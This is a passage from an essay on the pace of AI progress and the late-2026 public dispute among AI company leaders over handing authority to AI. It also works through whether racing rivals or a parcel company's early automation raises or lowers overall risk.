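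The speed of change matters even if every new technology is useful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and far riskier decision. If technology moved ten times as fast, people would have a tenth as much time to think about each development, as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

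Better advice from AI could make up for some of the lost time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this, but argues that some decisions will come too early for such help, and that some agreements are possible only beforehand. For example, rivals may agree to share power while neither knows who will win, but once one has won, it will have little reason to sign.

### The argument among AI companies in November 2026

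In late 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how many decisions people should hand to AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His remark closest to machine management came in November 2024, when he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research teams and "they'll be ordering humans" or other AI systems around. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

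Executives at rival companies rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

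He opposes AI governing society, but he thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to do a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thinks it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision.

Running a company falls between Amodei's two categories. Setting tomorrow's parcel prices is a task, but deciding which towns lose their depots is more like governing, because it affects people who had no say in it. A company is easier to leave than a government, since its workers can resign and its customers can use another carrier. But if one AI manager ran most of the employers in a town, resigning would offer much less protection.

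Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

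All these companies sell AI that automates work, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so their leaders had commercial reasons to sound reassuring. What they build and what limits they accept are better evidence of their views. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company should keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would conflict with advice to automate as fast as possible, provided that somebody could measure and enforce it.

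Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he called this a consensus because people share an intuition "that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

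An engineer who was helping to build superintelligence at a large AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo something similar. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that rule by a superintelligent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived.

### Does inevitability favour haste?

People usually try to delay an inevitable event if they expect it to be bad. Doctors, for example, try to postpone death even though everybody dies. If an inevitable event will be good, its benefits are the reason to want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues' argument for speed therefore depends on the benefits they expect from automation, and calling it inevitable adds very little to the argument.

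Inevitability can even weaken the case for hurrying. If Bell had not filed for his patent on 14 February 1876, the world would still have had Gray's telephone almost as soon. If AI managers are inevitable in the same way, an engineer who joins Mechanize may bring them forward by only a few days. That engineer's work would then do little harm but also save few lives. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so Mechanize presumably thinks individual effort makes some difference.

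History also gives less support for a fixed future than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Their examples show that people invent the same things, not that they use them in the same way. Every industrial country built factories, but some banned child labour in them decades before others. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can steer technology by developing some kinds sooner than others. Another reply, *human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this inevitability is what takes away human agency.

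Hurrying can still make sense if being early changes who controls the technology or how safely people introduce it. Foresters sometimes start a small fire on a damp, windless day so that the undergrowth doesn't burn in a dry August. The undergrowth will burn eventually, but they start the fire early because the conditions are better.

The argument about careless rivals relies on these exceptions, and whether it holds depends partly on how much risk hurrying adds. Suppose that disaster is 5 per cent likely if a careful developer leads in AI and 10 per cent likely if a careless one does. At a normal pace each is equally likely to lead, so the overall risk is 7.5 per cent. The careful developer can raise its chance of leading to 70 per cent by hurrying, but this leaves everyone less time for testing. If that raises both risks by a tenth, the overall risk falls to about 7.2 per cent, and the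 careful developer is right to hurry. If it raises both by a fifth, the overall risk rises to 7.8 per cent.

The rival probably considers itself the careful one. If it hurries too, each developer again has an even chance of leading, but both have done less testing. The overall risk is then between 8.3 and 9 per cent, higher than if neither had hurried. The developers are in the same position as the ten carriers. An agreement to slow down would help both if each could check that the other was keeping it.

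People disagree about how hard it would be to keep control of AI. Byrnes, in *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run*, considers it an unprecedented global challenge, if it is possible at all. He notes that many others expect AI to remain a tool, either naturally or through ordinary regulation. If they are right, the risks are much smaller and the benefits of speed count for more.

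A parcel company rarely qualifies for the first exception. If Alder rents an AI manager before Birch does, the developer still controls the technology, and Alder's early payments help the developer move faster. Alder might qualify for the second exception if it gave an AI one depot, kept people there who could take over, and told insurers and regulators what went wrong. Other carriers could then avoid the same mistakes. That would be a public-spirited reason to start early with one depot, but not to hand over all sixty before Birch does.
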